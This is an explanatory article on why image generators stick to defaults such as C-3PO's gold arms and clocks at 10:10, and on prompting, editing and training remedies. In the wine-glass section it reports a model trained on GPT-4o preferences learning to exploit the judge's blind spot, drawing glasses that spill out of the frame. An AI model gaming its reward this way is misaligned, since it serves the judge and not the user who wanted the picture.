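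Suppose the main prompt is "C-3PO with a blue left arm". The negative prompt "gold" would push gold out of the whole picture, including the right arm. The negative prompt "C-3PO" should work better in theory, because both prompts describe the droid and differ mostly in the blue arm. In the invented silver-leg example, this kind of comparison raised the chance of silver from 34% to 96%.

But then guidance no longer strengthens the droid itself. If the two prompts are identical, their difference is zero and the system generates the image without guidance. This probably explains why most of the characters still appeared when He and colleagues used each character's name as both the prompt and the negative prompt.

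Negative prompts also work only in systems that accept them. DALL-E had no setting for them, and typing "no gold arms" into the ordinary prompt doesn't do the same thing, because image generators handle negation poorly. Some newer methods apply the subtraction inside the model's attention layers instead of to the final noise estimate. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) does this for FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

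### Subtracting the ordinary subject

It is possible to keep normal guidance and add a comparison with the ordinary subject. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, call their version CI-Diff. For "a hairy octopus", the noise estimate is

$$\hat{\varepsilon}=\varepsilon_\varnothing+s\,(\varepsilon_{\text{hairy octopus}}-\varepsilon_\varnothing)+r\,(\varepsilon_{\text{hairy octopus}}-\varepsilon_{\text{octopus}}).$$

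The term with $s$ is ordinary guidance, which strengthens the whole prompt. The term with $r$ strengthens only what "hairy" adds to "octopus". Jiang and colleagues tested the method on RareBench, a set of prompts for things with unusual features, with 40 prompts in each category. These are scores from an AI judge:

| The prompt asks for an unusual | SDXL | SDXL with CI-Diff | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 with CI-Diff |
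|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | 66.5 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 93.0 |
| Shape | 69.5 | 70.5 | 78.5 | 89.5 |
| Texture | 75.0 | 84.5 | 77.0 | 90.5 |
| Action | 56.5 | 72.5 | 76.5 | 91.0 |
| Relation between objects | 46.0 | 52.5 | 74.0 | 76.5 |

The gains are largest for features of a single subject, which is encouraging for the blue arm. But many of the prompts add something the subject normally lacks, such as a beard on an apple, rather than replacing a colour it already has.

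The subtraction may also account for only part of the improvement. Jiang and colleagues tried replacing "octopus" in the last term with an irrelevant subject, such as a car, or with an empty prompt. Both still gave better results than plain Stable Diffusion 3.5, although the matching subject worked best. With an empty prompt, the formula is ordinary guidance of strength $s+r$. Some of the improvement could therefore come from stronger guidance, or from an outline of the subject that the method also supplies.

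That outline is there because the extra term can ruin the subject's shape. An $r$ of 5 worked best on average, but an $r$ of 9 made the octopus extremely blurry.

### Pictures as instructions

ControlNet, a common add-on for diffusion models, lets users specify an image's structure with another picture, such as an outline or a posed stick figure. A trained copy of part of the model processes this picture and adds its output to the calculations of the original model, which stays unchanged.

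IP-Adapter is an add-on that guides appearance by turning a reference picture into a short list of numbers. Extra attention layers let the generator use these numbers alongside the text. *FreeCus* (2025) needs no trained add-on in FLUX.1. It shares some of the model's attention from the reference picture with the new picture during generation.

Whether to use a structural or an appearance reference depends on which default needs to change. The time on a clock depends on the angles of its hands, so a plain diagram contains everything the model needs. Adding one raised the share of fully correct clock pictures by 37 percentage points compared with giving the time in digits. An outline of C-3PO can show where his left arm is, but showing that the arm should be blue requires a coloured reference. This could be as rough as an ordinary picture of him with the arm painted over.

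A coloured reference can also transfer things the user doesn't want. IP-Adapter encodes the whole picture as numbers without marking the arm as the part to copy, so a film still might contribute its lighting, desert background and two gold arms. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by removing the background from their reference and keeping only its edges. They also omit the outline from the earliest and latest steps so that it doesn't interfere with the layout or fine texture.

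Users of commercial products often have less control. The platforms that Cazzaniga used had no setting for how strongly a reference image affects the output, so he could only include an instruction in the prompt to copy just the hand angles. The diagram's plain dials may still have influenced the style. Some models, such as Krea 2, got many clocks wrong even with the diagram attached.

### Making every word count

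Attention determines how much each patch of an unfinished picture draws on each word of the prompt. If no patch draws much on a word, the model may leave out what it describes. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) corrects this during generation by requiring every subject in the prompt to dominate at least one patch. In simplified form, it calculates

$$L=\max_s\Big(1-\max_i A_{i,s}\Big),$$

where $A_{i,s}$ is the attention from patch $i$ to subject word $s$. $L$ is large when even the best patch for some subject has little attention on it. The method then adjusts the unfinished picture to make $L$ smaller.

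*Attend-and-Excite* targets missing subjects and only indirectly improves the match between subjects and their attributes. With the prompt "C-3PO with a blue left arm", the droid is already present. Extending the method to the word "blue" would guarantee only that some patch of the image responds to that word, and the patch could be on the wall instead of the arm.

SynGen, a later method from the same generation of models, tries to make an adjective and its noun affect the same part of the picture. In the RareBench results from Jiang and colleagues, it scored 76.5 for unusual properties, compared with 58.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only 51 for unusual textures, compared with 49. Plain Stable Diffusion 3.5 did better than SynGen on both, so using a newer model may help more than steering an old one.

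Older models usually have separate attention layers for the prompt, but newer ones such as FLUX and Qwen-Image put words and image patches into one shared attention calculation. *Rethinking Cross-Modal Interaction in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2025) argues that this dilutes the prompt, because patches greatly outnumber words. In a hypothetical case where 4,000 patches and 200 pieces of text all had equal scores, the whole prompt would get less than 5% of the attention, though a trained model can give important words higher scores. The paper argues that the text should count for more in the early steps, when the layout forms.

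Older attention methods don't transfer easily to this design. *AttnRouter* (2026) found that existing editing techniques either did worse or failed completely on a recent Qwen editing model. Methods built for the new design include:

- *TexTailor* (2026), which tests the model one block at a time by removing the block, switching off the text in it or strengthening that text. This shows which blocks matter most for colour, shape and position, and the method then strengthens the prompt in those blocks.
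- *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026), which intervenes on the words for an object and, when an attribute is missing, on the word for the attribute too.

Both are better suited to producing the blue arm because they can act on the colour. However, their tests cover colours, shapes and textures in general, so success on them wouldn't show they can overcome a default as strong as C-3PO's.

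### Replacing one thing at a time

*Replace in Translation* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) starts with a familiar scene and changes it in stages. For "a cat astronaut riding a horse on the moon", the starting point is a man riding a horse on grassland. The first stage turns the man into an astronaut and the grassland into the moon, and the next turns the astronaut into a cat. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, plans the replacements, and a system built on ControlNet carries them out. After each stage, the system answers questions about the picture. If fewer than about 60% of the answers are positive, it goes back and tries again.

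Li and colleagues measured the share of requested things that appeared in the picture:

| Things requested | Replace in Translation | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 91% | 86% |
| Three | 84% | 82% |
| Five | 45% | 41% |

The gains are small. When prompts included five things, more than half were still missing from the pictures on average. For prompts with mixed numbers, the result is unclear because the paper gives 62% in its table and 80% in its text. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the control model, so the method isn't entirely free of training.

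The test checks whether objects are present, not whether they have the right features. Even if it checked features, its pass mark could let through an image without the blue arm. Suppose the questions are whether the picture shows a robot, whether the robot looks like C-3PO and whether his left arm is blue. An all-gold droid gets two yes answers out of three, or 67%, and passes. A system that checks for a single changed feature should require a yes to the question about that feature.

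### Editing a finished picture

Editing separates drawing the subject from changing it. The default can even help at first, because the user needs an ordinary C-3PO to edit.

Useful measurements come from a study of how AI models interpret pictures. To create test images, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, used Google's Gemini to edit pictures against their defaults, for example by turning an octagonal stop sign into a diamond. Two people then judged each edit without knowing what it was supposed to show. The team kept a picture only if both gave the intended answer and approved its quality:

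| Change | Edits judged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of a traffic sign | 133 | 90% |
| Colour of an animal | 135 | 89% |
| Direction an object faces | 158 | 51% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 208 | 38% |
| Number of an animal's legs | 302 | 36% |

Colour may be easier to edit because the animal's structure can stay the same, whereas an extra leg has to fit the body and pose. Some rejected edits were only blurry or ambiguous, so defaults don't explain every failure. The edits recoloured whole animals, and changing only C-3PO's left arm is harder because the editor has to find the correct arm and leave the other gold.

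Harder edits are less reliable. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 58 editing systems on 1,000 tasks, including 100 classed as counterfactual. A task counted as solved only if an AI judge gave the edit full marks for following the instruction, for visual quality and for preserving the rest of the picture. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst solved 72% of the counterfactual tasks with English instructions, and Nano Banana Pro 65%. The best open models solved only 21%.

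These tasks aren't all like the blue arm. In 70 of them, the model has to work out what would happen if a fact or law of nature were different. The other 30 involve creating or correcting an oddity, and a correction moves the picture towards the default.

### Planning, checking and trying again

Yang and colleagues also built RISE-Agent, which adds planning and checking to an existing image editor. GPT-5.1 works out what the finished picture should look like and writes an explicit instruction. Then either the open model FLUX.2 Klein 9B or a conventional program with tools such as line drawing and recolouring makes the edit. Gemini-3-Flash inspects the result and can accept it, request a small repair or send the task back for a new plan.

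With this help, FLUX.2 Klein 9B solved 66% of counterfactual tasks in English, up from 17%, and 54% in Chinese, up from 9%. Gemini-3-Flash helped the system choose its pictures and later awarded two of the three final marks, which may have inflated the score. The comparison also changes the planner, the tools and the checker at once, so it doesn't show which helped most.

Planning within a single model seems to help less. BAGEL solved 2% of the counterfactual edits without written reasoning and 10% with it, a gain in line with its improvement on CF-World. For Step1X-Edit, thinking and then reviewing the result raised the score from 14% to 19% in English but lowered it from 15% to 14% in Chinese. With only 100 tasks, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

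A simpler approach is to make several pictures and keep the best. *RePair* (2026), a method for creating difficult examples for image search, makes several versions of each edit from different random inputs and selects one. If each picture independently has a probability $p$ of being right, the chance of getting at least one right picture out of $n$ is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a model succeeds one time in three, generating five images gives an 87% chance of at least one success. The chance is only 5% if it succeeds one time in 100. Generating more images therefore helps little when the model almost always produces the default.

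An automatic checker also becomes less useful when correct pictures are rare. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct pictures and 10% of wrong ones. If half the pictures are correct, about 90% of those it accepts will be correct. If only 2% are correct, that falls to 16%.

Wang and colleagues found that the checker can have defaults of its own. In one example, a model answered that a three-legged peacock had two legs. A checker with the same problem might report a gold arm when the arm is blue, and the system would throw away the picture the user wanted. Showing the checker 16 examples with correct answers raised accuracy on pictures that contradicted a default by 27 points for the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, and by 15 points for the 32B version. Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed.

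### C-3PO with a blue left arm

The following sequence is an untested worked example. It assumes the user has an editor that can limit changes to a marked area.

| Step | Cause it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off prompt rewriting, or read the rewritten prompt | A language model may remove the droid's name or add unwanted details | The product may not allow either |
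| Generate an ordinary C-3PO facing the viewer, with both arms visible | The strong default, which is useful at this stage | The product may refuse to draw him |
| Mark the arm on the right side of the picture and ask for "blue metal" there | Blue in the wrong place, confusion between left and right, and the name's link to gold | The editor may leave the arm gold or change its shape |
| Ask another model for the colour of each arm, then look at the picture | Errors that the editor missed | The checker may report the usual gold |
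| If the arm is still gold, recolour it in ordinary photo software | The learned default, which photo software doesn't have | Reflections and shadows may look wrong |

When C-3PO faces the viewer, his left arm is on the right side of the picture. Marking the arm avoids explaining this in words. The editing instruction also doesn't need to name him, although the editor may still recognise him from the picture.

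If the user wants a new pose or scene, the easiest way is to get the gold droid right in that pose or scene first, then colour the arm. With an open model, the user could instead set the pose with ControlNet and add CI-Diff's comparison between "C-3PO with a blue left arm" and "C-3PO". That might produce the blue arm without a separate edit, but nobody seems to have tested it on C-3PO.

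## What can developers change in the training data or the model?

Developers can change which pictures a model learns from, how the captions describe them, and how the finished model responds to a prompt. Changing the mix of pictures may not be enough. Researchers trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on about 10,000 clocks, in which 10:10 appeared less often than the average time, but the model still drew the correct time for fewer than 1% of written times. When they gave the model a new way to receive the time and showed it during training where each hand was, accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%.

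### Removing duplicates

Removing duplicates is the standard remedy for copying. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company used an earlier model to generate pictures for 50,000 training captions and found a few hundred copies. Every copied picture had near-duplicates in the training data. OpenAI then grouped similar pictures and kept one from each group, which removed almost a quarter of the data. A model trained on the remaining pictures produced no copies for the same 50,000 captions, and human raters slightly preferred it.

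Removing duplicates has a smaller effect in some tests. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* removed 5,275 near-duplicates from 50,000 tiny pictures and retrained a small model, which reproduced 986 training pictures, down from 1,280. The researchers expected a larger effect for models such as Stable Diffusion, where copying depends more on duplication. The fivefold reduction that Stable Diffusion's developers later reported is consistent with this expectation. Removing duplicates remains common. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), for example, removes about 20% of its candidate pictures this way.

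But removing duplicates barely affects a default, because different pictures of the same look aren't duplicates. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) describe an open training set of 103.8 million pictures. They used a copy-detection model to score how similar two pictures are, and kept only one of any pair that scored above 0.75. They kept related but visibly different pictures, such as frames from the same series, to preserve variety. This filtering would probably keep all of a thousand different photos of a gold droid.

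Suppose 500 of the 990 gold C-3POs in the earlier invented example are copies of one poster. Removing all but one copy leaves 491 gold droids and ten with a red arm, so the red arm's share rises only from 1% to 2%.

Removing duplicates could even make a rare version rarer. OpenAI found that its near-duplicates included pictures of the same clock showing different times, which a model needs to learn what the hands mean. The raters' preference suggests that removing them did no general harm, but OpenAI doesn't report a test of clock times. A film still of C-3PO and a copy with one arm painted blue might also count as duplicates. Aubin and colleagues keep the picture with the higher resolution and aesthetic score, so their rule could discard the blue-armed version.

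### Giving rare versions more weight

A developer can also make rare pictures count for more in training. OpenAI did this after its filters for violent and sexual content had cut captions containing "woman" by 14% and captions containing "man" by 6%. A classifier estimated how much more common each kind of picture had been before filtering. If a kind had been four times as common, each remaining picture of it counted four times. With this weighting, captions containing "man" were down 1% from their level before filtering, and captions containing "woman" were up 1%.

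In the invented C-3PO data, a weight of 99 on each of the ten red-armed pictures would give them as much total influence as the 990 gold ones. Half of the new pictures made from his name alone might then have a red arm, which most users wouldn't want. The weighting has roughly the same effect as adding 98 copies of each red-armed picture, so the model may also memorise those ten pictures. Weighting can't help the model draw a blue arm if no training picture shows one.

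Varying the captions should reduce the risk of copying, although in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) this came with a moderate loss of image quality at higher levels of repetition.

### Rewriting captions

Web captions often leave out ordinary features such as the colour of a droid's arms. Developers can use an AI model to write a fuller caption for each picture, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 3 in 2023. In an example from Aubin and colleagues, the original caption of a plant diagram mentions only roots, stems and leaves. One of the new captions adds that the flower is pink and the leaves are green.

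If captions routinely mention C-3PO's gold arms, the model has a better chance of learning that a prompt can change arm colour. Fuller captions can also make the model follow an instruction more often without changing how common each version is in the training images. In the earlier silver-leg example, people mentioned the leg in 50 of every 1,000 captions of pictures that show it, and the model produced it 34% of the time when asked. If an AI captioner mentioned it in 900 of every 1,000, with the same rate of false mentions, the model would produce it about 90% of the time when asked.

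This depends on the captioner, which can have its own defaults. If it defaults to gold and mentions the silver leg in only 100 of every 1,000 captions, the figure drops to about 50%.

Using a single captioner can also narrow the range of prompts a model handles well. Aubin and colleagues therefore used four, one of which writes short captions that resemble ordinary prompts. Rewriting captions took about 79% of the 175,000 GPU-hours they used to build the dataset. A model trained only on this dataset scored competitively on two general tests of prompt following, but those scores don't show whether it can overcome a default.

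About 13% of the pictures in the dataset were made by image generators, including two FLUX models. These pictures may pass on their generators' defaults. If a generator draws 10:10 for a prompt that asks for 2:35, and the prompt becomes the picture's caption, the next model learns to associate "2:35" with hands at 10:10. Aubin and colleagues report that moderate amounts of generated pictures improve the match between text and image overall, so the benefit may still outweigh this problem.

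### Teaching a model to tell the time

*Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* directly tests whether better data can remove a default, using clocks. The researchers drew clocks with a program, used an image generator to make them look like photos, and kept the exact hand angles as labels. The resulting 10,406 pictures cover nearly every minute of the 12-hour dial, with an average of 14.5 pictures for each minute but only about 6 for each minute around 10:10.

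They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on these clocks, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of pictures. One version received the time as ordinary text. The other received the angles of the hands, calculated for hour $h$ and minute $m$ as

$$\theta_h = 2\pi\,\frac{(h \bmod 12)+m/60}{12}, \qquad \theta_m = 2\pi\,\frac{m}{60}.$$

At 2:35, the hour hand is at 77.5° and the minute hand is at 210°. The system represents each angle by its sine and cosine, so that nearly identical directions, such as 359° and 1°, have nearly identical values. A small network turns these values into two special tokens, one per hand, which replace words in the prompt before it reaches the text encoder.

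The model also has to learn which hand each token controls. In 55% of the training examples, the software restricts each token's influence to a box around the correct hand. In 30%, the box covers the whole clock, and in 15% there is no box. Users don't have to supply a box to generate an image.

A clock counts as right if both hands are within 6° of the target. Three automatic readers checked 960 pictures per version, and the ranges cover their results:

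| Version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Clocks right |
|---|---|
| Original model, time in the prompt | 0.4–0.9% |
| Original model, hands described in words | 0.3–0.8% |
| Fine-tuned on the clocks, time as text | 0.2–0.7% |
| Fine-tuned with angle tokens but no boxes | 8.9–10.2% |
| Full method | 63.1–77.7% |

The third row shows that the default is only part of the problem. The fine-tuned model had seen thousands of clocks set to other times and still couldn't draw a time written in the prompt. The text encoder, which the researchers left unchanged, probably didn't turn "2:35" into anything the image component could use.

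They credit the angle tokens for the improvement, but without the boxes the tokens reached only about 10% accuracy. The text version apparently had no boxes, so it isn't clear how well written times would work with them. Accuracy averaged 72% across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 11 points, largely because some runs swapped the hands more often than others.

The same approach worked for portions of round objects, such as 40% of a cookie. A separate model trained for this came within 10 percentage points of the requested portion in 89% of pictures of objects it hadn't been trained on, compared with about 20% for the unmodified models. So the skill can transfer to new objects, but only for features that an angle can describe, which excludes the colour of an arm.

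### An algorithm for watches

*A Cognitive-Inspired Algorithm for Mitigating Temporal Bias in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Watch Images* (Mohammed, Safar and AlRashid Agha, 2026) tests a way to reduce Stable Diffusion 1.5's tendency to draw watches set to 10:10. The method gives more weight to the words that specify a time and penalises images in which the hands are close to 10:10. The paper reports that the rate of unwanted 10:10 watches fell from 89.2% to 21.1% and "temporal accuracy" rose from 0.634 to 0.912.

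The accuracy figure is not the share of watches that show the right time. It is a closeness score,

$$1-\frac{|h_{\text{pred}}-h_{\text{target}}|+|m_{\text{pred}}-m_{\text{target}}|/60}{12},$$

where "pred" marks the time read from the picture. If someone asks for 9:30 and gets 10:10, the score is still 0.89. An average of 0.912 corresponds to an average error of about one hour, so many of the watches could be wrong.

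The results section also presents five figures as samples of generated images, but according to a statement at the end, a Python drawing script made them. The table gives results for three alternative methods, including training on balanced times, but in the text these are only comparisons that "could be included". These inconsistencies don't prove that the method fails, but someone else should reproduce the results before developers rely on them.

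### Rewarding a full wine glass

If photos of an unusual version of a subject are scarce, developers can train the model on its own attempts. Rapidata's *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses* describes doing this with reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce outputs that a judge prefers. Rapidata has a commercial interest in the result because it sells human feedback, which the experiment compares with an AI judge.

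Stable Diffusion generated 12,800 pairs of pictures for the prompt "completely full wine glass". People chose the better picture in each pair for one version of the model, and GPT-4o chose for the other. Both used the same seven worked examples and the same criteria, in order of priority: exactly one glass, a side view, a proper stem with the whole bowl visible, a full glass, and wine as the liquid. Fullness ranked fourth because the original model's glasses were often deformed.

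According to Rapidata, both versions drew fuller glasses than the original model. But it doesn't report how many glasses were full, or whether either version could draw a full mug or martini glass. The training rewarded success on one prompt, so there is little reason to assume that either version learned to draw other vessels full.

The experiment shows how a model can learn to produce images that the judge selects instead of images that the user wants. GPT-4o couldn't detect when a bowl extended beyond the edge of the picture, so it didn't penalise this, and the model trained on its choices increasingly drew glasses that didn't fit in the frame. Without the list of criteria, training collapsed with either judge. Another training method produced full glasses, but the liquid looked more like beer. That model may have borrowed from a different canonical picture, since people often photograph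 beer filled to the top.

Similarly, if a judge mistook C-3PO's blue arm for a gold one, training would punish the model for getting the picture right.

Preference training doesn't always need a judge. The clock researchers used a related method to stop their model from swapping the hands. For each training picture, they compared the correct prompt $c^+$ with a version $c^-$ in which the two angle tokens had traded places, and added the loss

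$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(c^+)-r(c^-)\,]\big).$$

Here $r$ measures how much better the model predicts the picture's noise than a fixed reference model does, $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The loss is small when the model has improved more with the correct prompt than with the swapped one. Training with this loss raised accuracy by 5 to 12 points. The labels determine which prompt is right, so training doesn't depend on a judge whose errors the model could learn to exploit.

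Developers could try the same idea with C-3PO by pairing a picture of his red arm with one caption that says "red" and another that says "gold". They would need pictures with reliable labels, which they could make by editing ordinary ones.

### Editing what a model knows

Developers can also change how a model responds to a name without training it on new pictures. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) looked for where in Stable Diffusion to intervene. The researchers scrambled the numbers representing a key word in the prompt, such as "Van Gogh", so that the model no longer followed it. They then restored each layer's activity in turn to its values from a normal run and checked whether the right picture came back.

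Many layers in the image component could restore the picture, and which layers could do so differed for objects, styles, colours and actions. In the text encoder, only the first attention layer could restore it, at the last token of the subject's name.

This makes the text encoder a convenient place for an edit. Suppose a developer wants "R2-D2" to produce an ordinary robot. The method adjusts one set of weights in that layer, $W$, so that the input for the old caption, $k_i$, gives the output that normally belongs to the new caption, $v_i$:

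$$\min_W \sum_i \|Wk_i-v_i\|^2+\lambda\,\|W-W'\|^2.$$

The second term keeps $W$ close to the original weights $W'$, which limits damage to other subjects. The problem has an exact solution, so an edit takes less than a second. Basu and colleagues removed up to 50 artistic styles from one model. They also report that removing Van Gogh's style left Monet's intact, though their evidence for this is example pictures.

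This kind of removal may not last. The edit changes what the name retrieves but not the image component, so the model can presumably still draw R2-D2 if something else in the prompt, such as a description, points to him. Descriptions often produce famous characters without their names. Basu and colleagues measured success by how little the new pictures resembled the removed subject, which doesn't show whether a description could bring it back. OpenAI made a similar point when it explained its strict filters, saying that a developer can easily teach a model something later but making it forget is much harder.

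Deleting C-3PO also doesn't help someone who only wants to change his arm, because the droid disappears too.

Basu and colleagues also used the method to replace outdated facts, such as who is president of the United States. After the edit, pictures matched the new president better and the old one worse. A developer could perhaps use the same technique to give C-3PO his silver leg by default. But this would replace one fixed depiction with another, whereas an adjustable feature has to change with the prompt. To make "C-3PO with a blue left arm" work, the developer would have to map it to a caption that already produces the right picture, and such a caption may not exist.

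### What happens to ordinary requests

Any of these changes could make the usual version harder to get. In the clearest example, the model trained to draw portions of round objects sometimes draws a narrow slice when the prompt asks for a whole pizza, because 0° and 360° have the same sine and cosine. Adding the portion itself as a third number fixed this in the examples shown, but made the smallest slices too large. This error comes from how the system represents angles, so weakening a default may not cause the same problem.

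The other experiments leave the question open. The clock researchers tested quarter hours and times whose minutes aren't multiples of five, so they never asked for 10:10. Mohammed and colleagues penalised hands near 10:10, apparently regardless of the prompt, and their count of unwanted 10:10 watches excludes prompts that asked for that time. Rapidata doesn't report what its model draws for the prompt "a glass of wine", which should still produce a glass about half full.

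Developers may not have to weaken a default. In Cazzaniga's study, Seedream 5 Pro followed times written in the prompt despite its strong 10:10 default. Developers could likewise leave C-3PO gold when the prompt contains only his name, and teach the model to connect "blue left arm" with the arm. Better captions and correctly labelled edited pictures are both ways to teach that connection.
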